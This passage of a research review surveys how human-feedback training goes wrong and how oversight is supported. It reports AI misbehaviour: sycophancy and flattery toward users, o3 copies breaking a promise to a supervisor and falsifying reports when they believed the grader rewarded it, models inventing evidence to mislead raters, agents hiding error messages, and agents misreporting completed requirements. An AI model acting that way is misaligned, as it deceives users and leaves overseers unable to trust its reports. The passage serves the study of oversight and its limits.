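During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. But best-of-*n* sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

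Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same reward model can either reduce or increase agreement with a user's false belief, depending on how heavily a model is trained on it. For a given prompt, light training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavier training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and half correct them. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are especially charming, score 4. The agreeing answers therefore average 0.4, less than the corrections. At β = 10 (light training), the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 49%. At β = 1 (heavier training), it rises to 70%, because nearly all the extra probability goes to the charming answers.

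The researchers took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-*n* sampling then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. An average over all prompts could therefore show little change even though the model became more sycophantic on a large minority of them.

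Two studies from November 2026 suggest that raters' comparisons are not the only source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of comparisons and found that preferred answers were, on average, only slightly more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* examined the comparisons and fine-tuning examples used to train several models. The comparisons were more sycophantic than the examples only for the model OLMo 3.

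Small differences in the data can have large effects after training, as the 55% preference for length shows. But the second study suggests that a developer who cleans only the comparisons may leave much of the sycophancy in place.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI's faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how a new feedback signal can upset the balance among existing ones. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and for this update it added users' clicks. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so the contribution of the clicks alone remains unknown.

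None of the automatic tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, not on harm the model might do to well-meaning ones. Expert testers noticed a change in tone but didn't identify it as sycophancy.

The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the update had used as a reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the trial. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of its release process. After withdrawing the update, it began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback before a launch.

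The update went to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company concluded that no single default personality could suit all of them, and promised more ways for users to adjust the model's behaviour.

### Models that follow the grader

A sycophantic model may have learned only that agreement tends to score well. A more capable model could form beliefs about what earns a high score from its grader, such as a reward model or an automatic test, and act on those beliefs. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

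Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

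In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Saved copy | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy kept its promise in most runs when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would have thought it trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

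The researchers also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those three. This makes it unlikely that later copies of the model were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in some coding tasks but small or uncertain in others.

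These results show one way raters' errors could spread further. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader can apply a known bias in situations that never came up in training, and correcting the model in one setting may teach it only what the grader rewards there. However, these copies had no safety training and their graders were automatic, so the results don't show that released models behave this way or that they would follow human raters.

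### How well the remedies work

Defenders of human feedback reply that developers know about these problems and have ways to limit them.

The simplest remedy is to keep the model close to the reference model (with a KL penalty) or to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on quality. With a KL penalty, the proxy's score was higher at any given distance from the starting model, but the gold score was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges preferred the model with longer answers 55% of the time.

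To stop optimizing at the right moment, a developer must notice when quality peaks. The reward model's score doesn't show this, so the developer needs fresh human judgements. These can reveal where the reward model mispredicts raters, but not where raters share a bias.

Fresh judgements can also train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the gold score if *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *d* = 4, the gold score rises from 2.6 with one long round to 4.0 with four short ones. They didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

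A developer can also train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. If one model mistakenly scores an answer 8 and two others score it 1, using the lowest score avoids the mistake. Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models gives some indirect support for this approach, since the gap between the models' scores exposed an error in at least one of them. But if all the reward models learn from raters who favour long answers, they will all favour long answers, and their agreement will look like evidence that the scores are right. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may be strongly correlated.

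Correcting the data addresses the bias more directly. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score, before and after | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy, before and after | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |

On Stack Exchange, this worked well. PPO made the model's answers shorter, and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward model still favoured longer answers. The alternative of penalising length in the score often stopped PPO from learning at all. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) did better than a plain length penalty by changing how the reward model learns, so that length has less influence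 on its scores.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with the charming answers, at β = 1, subtracting 0.85 from the score of every agreeing answer would bring the share of such answers back to 50%. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so a program must recognise both false beliefs and agreement, which can be subtle. They haven't tested their version, but they cite an earlier study in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

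Finally, developers can tell raters to mark flattery down, as some of OpenAI's contractors have done. In the closest test of this, Sharma and colleagues instructed a reward model instead of people. They put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation, and the model picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. Such instructions can help raters who would otherwise reward pleasant answers, but not those who can't tell which answer is true. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters should judge other people's prompts, because users may favour answers that share their own misconceptions. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, it is a reason not to rely on thumbs-up clicks, which come from the users themselves.

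### Whether feedback still helps on balance

Human feedback still improves systems despite these errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose before it fell, so a developer who stops in time keeps the improvement. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic also made the result more truthful. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen this way from 4,096 candidates were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

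Many of the best-known results, such as raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3, come from asking raters again. They show that people like the trained model better, which has some value, but they can't reveal errors that the raters share. The 2017 robot experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers could check the results against a true reward that the agent never received. Feedback is most clearly beneficial when people can see what they are judging and developers can check the result another way.

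Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish tractable problems, which better methods could solve within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which require supplementing or replacing RLHF. Careless mistakes by raters are tractable because developers can give raters more time or choose them more carefully. A reward model's tendency to learn the wrong lesson from correct labels is also tractable, because larger models and more varied data can reduce it.

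Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that a model can exploit the imperfect reward model used to train it. Gao and colleagues' curves fit this view, since larger proxies lowered *b* and postponed the peak but did not remove it. Casper and colleagues also consider it fundamental that people can be misled. More careful rating would have helped little with the hardest of the 266 misconceptions, because the raters didn't know enough to tell which answer was false.

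## What happens when people cannot check the work

People can reward a model only for qualities they can detect. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for a total approval rate of 64%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, total approval rises to 74% although the model is no more accurate. To reach 74% through accuracy alone, the model would have to answer 85% of questions correctly. On hard questions, learning to give convincing answers may be much easier than learning to give correct ones, and can earn the same reward.

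### Convincing raters without improving

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters. They used PPO to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

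Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and could refer to the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
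|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the models invented evidence that sounded more relevant and made arguments with fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

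Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the study's code. The training program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer language model and the general reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code.

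The critics repeated only one of the three settings and ran no tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that human raters in practice also have limited information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it shows what can happen when the reward hardly depends on the truth, and that people given a few minutes often don't notice. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

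### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of partial observation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the problem, in which a rater sees part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest and judges the agent by the average value of everything that could have happened. Standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

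In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program. The rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A log that doesn't mention the second program is ambiguous, because the agent may never have tried to install it, an outcome worth 1, or may have hidden a failure, worth −5. A rater who thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure values this log at

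0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5

An openly reported failure is worth −4. Suppose the agent could also try to fix the error. An attempt works one time in five, and a successful fix is worth 11.

| What the agent does after the failure | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | −4 | −4 |
| Tries to fix the error and reports the result | −1 | −1 |
| Hides the error | −5 | −0.5 |

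Hiding the error is the worst choice but gets the highest rating. It would be rated below a repair attempt only if the rater's suspicion exceeded 33%, and below an open report only if suspicion exceeded 83%. But suspicion also lowers the rating of an honest agent that stopped after installing the driver, because its log looks identical to that of an agent that hid the error.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than it would with the truly best behaviour because it makes raters overestimate its performance by more. In the second failure, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating it. Suppose a quiet successful installation is worth 6, a success with a long, unwanted log is worth 5, and not trying is worth 1. A rater who sees no message and thinks success is only 10% likely will value the quiet installation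 at 1.5, so the agent learns to produce the long log.

The researchers proved that if training settles on behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't, that behaviour must show at least one of these failures. The proof, which also covers DPO, assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who make no careless mistakes beyond those the Bradley–Terry formula allows, so more data or more attentive raters wouldn't solve the problem.

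Developers could instead try to account for what raters believe. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, and it found the best behaviour in three of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea. For example, when people praised the robot hand that only seemed to be grasping a ball, the algorithm would treat their praise as praise for grasping, which they thought they saw. This is difficult because nobody can describe a real rater's beliefs precisely.

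### Checking an agent's work

People who oversee AI agents often have the full record of a run but too little time to read it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats this as partial observation too, because an evaluator who can't assess the whole run judges only part of it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent's record of its work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser and logged its steps with explanations and screenshots.

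In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any point. Together, the person and the agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes wrong, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

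The second study compared three ways of summarising a task an agent had finished. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

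For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked such a list to the relevant parts of the log. Participants judged 48 answers with each display, half of which were wrong.

| | Plain log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

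Judging by the study's averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from fewer rejections of right answers. With so few participants, the differences in speed and confidence are also uncertain. The researchers suspect that green ticks beside completed requirements added to people's confidence. They placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick.

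Developers who supervise coding agents take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in the display studies checked only a few tasks in an hour, so they had little time to develop approval fatigue.

### Critics that point out errors

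AI could help raters by pointing out possible flaws in the work. The argument is that checking work is often easier than doing it, and checking one specific criticism is easier still. Suppose a program should open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it tests whether a file's path begins with "/safedir". A reviewer may well miss the flaw. But once an AI critic points out that files in "/safedir-old" would also pass the test, almost any programmer can confirm it.

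*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

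CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own work, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers working alone still made the fewest false claims.

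The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the improved judgements, so the study can't show how much better the final product would be.

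### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A long answer is easier to check if someone first breaks it into separate claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. An AI checker split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each one and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

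| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% |
| A majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| The AI checker | 87.7% |
| The AI checker, with people judging the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The last row implies that the evidence raised people's accuracy on these sentences to about 85%. The effect depended heavily on what the AI displayed. Search results and quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When the AI also showed its verdicts and its confidence, people relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards a verdict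 made them less accurate.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar benefit in legal work. In a default judgment, a court rules for one side because the other hasn't responded. In the study, 204 people checked filings for such cases against a list of legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. With the assistant, they worked faster and more accurately. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes.

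This approach suits court filings because the law supplies the list. For an open-ended task, someone has to write the list, and it may not cover every error. One participant in the agent studies said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided.

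In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

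| What judges read or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser, who argued for one assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then combined their answers in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The first and third gains were statistically significant. The other changes could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether people learned anything they could apply to related questions. The single adviser is relevant to RLHF because it represents the usual arrangement, in which a person judges one model's case for its own answer. Judges who read a debate did better, but they were still wrong on more than four questions in ten, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

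Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, short debates tested in 2022 didn't help human judges who had limited access to the text under discussion. Later studies found a benefit when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Researchers have since used debate to train models. One 2026 study found that models trained this way exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback, while another found that debaters learned to exploit the judge.

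### When the helper shares the worker's mistakes

All of these methods depend on the helper noticing the worker's errors. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and a critic catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognise. Four wrong answers get through if the critic can recognise every error, but 12 get through if it shares the model's blind spots on half of them. Training then makes the surviving errors more common. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the data but add consistent new ones.

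A critic can be useful even if it shares an origin with the model it checks. CriticGPT started from the same trained model as the versions of ChatGPT used in the study, and it still found many errors in ChatGPT's work. Helpers that fail in different ways should do better. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, combining people and AI worked because human accuracy fell less on sentences that were difficult for the AI. Carro and colleagues saw a related effect when AI judges discussed their verdicts. On panels made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, but on mixed panels the pattern reversed.

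Researchers have no direct way to count the errors missed by all three of the model doing the work, the model helping to check it and the human reviewer. CriticGPT's main tests used bugs that contractors had inserted or that a rater had already noticed, so neither set would have included a bug that nobody could recognise.
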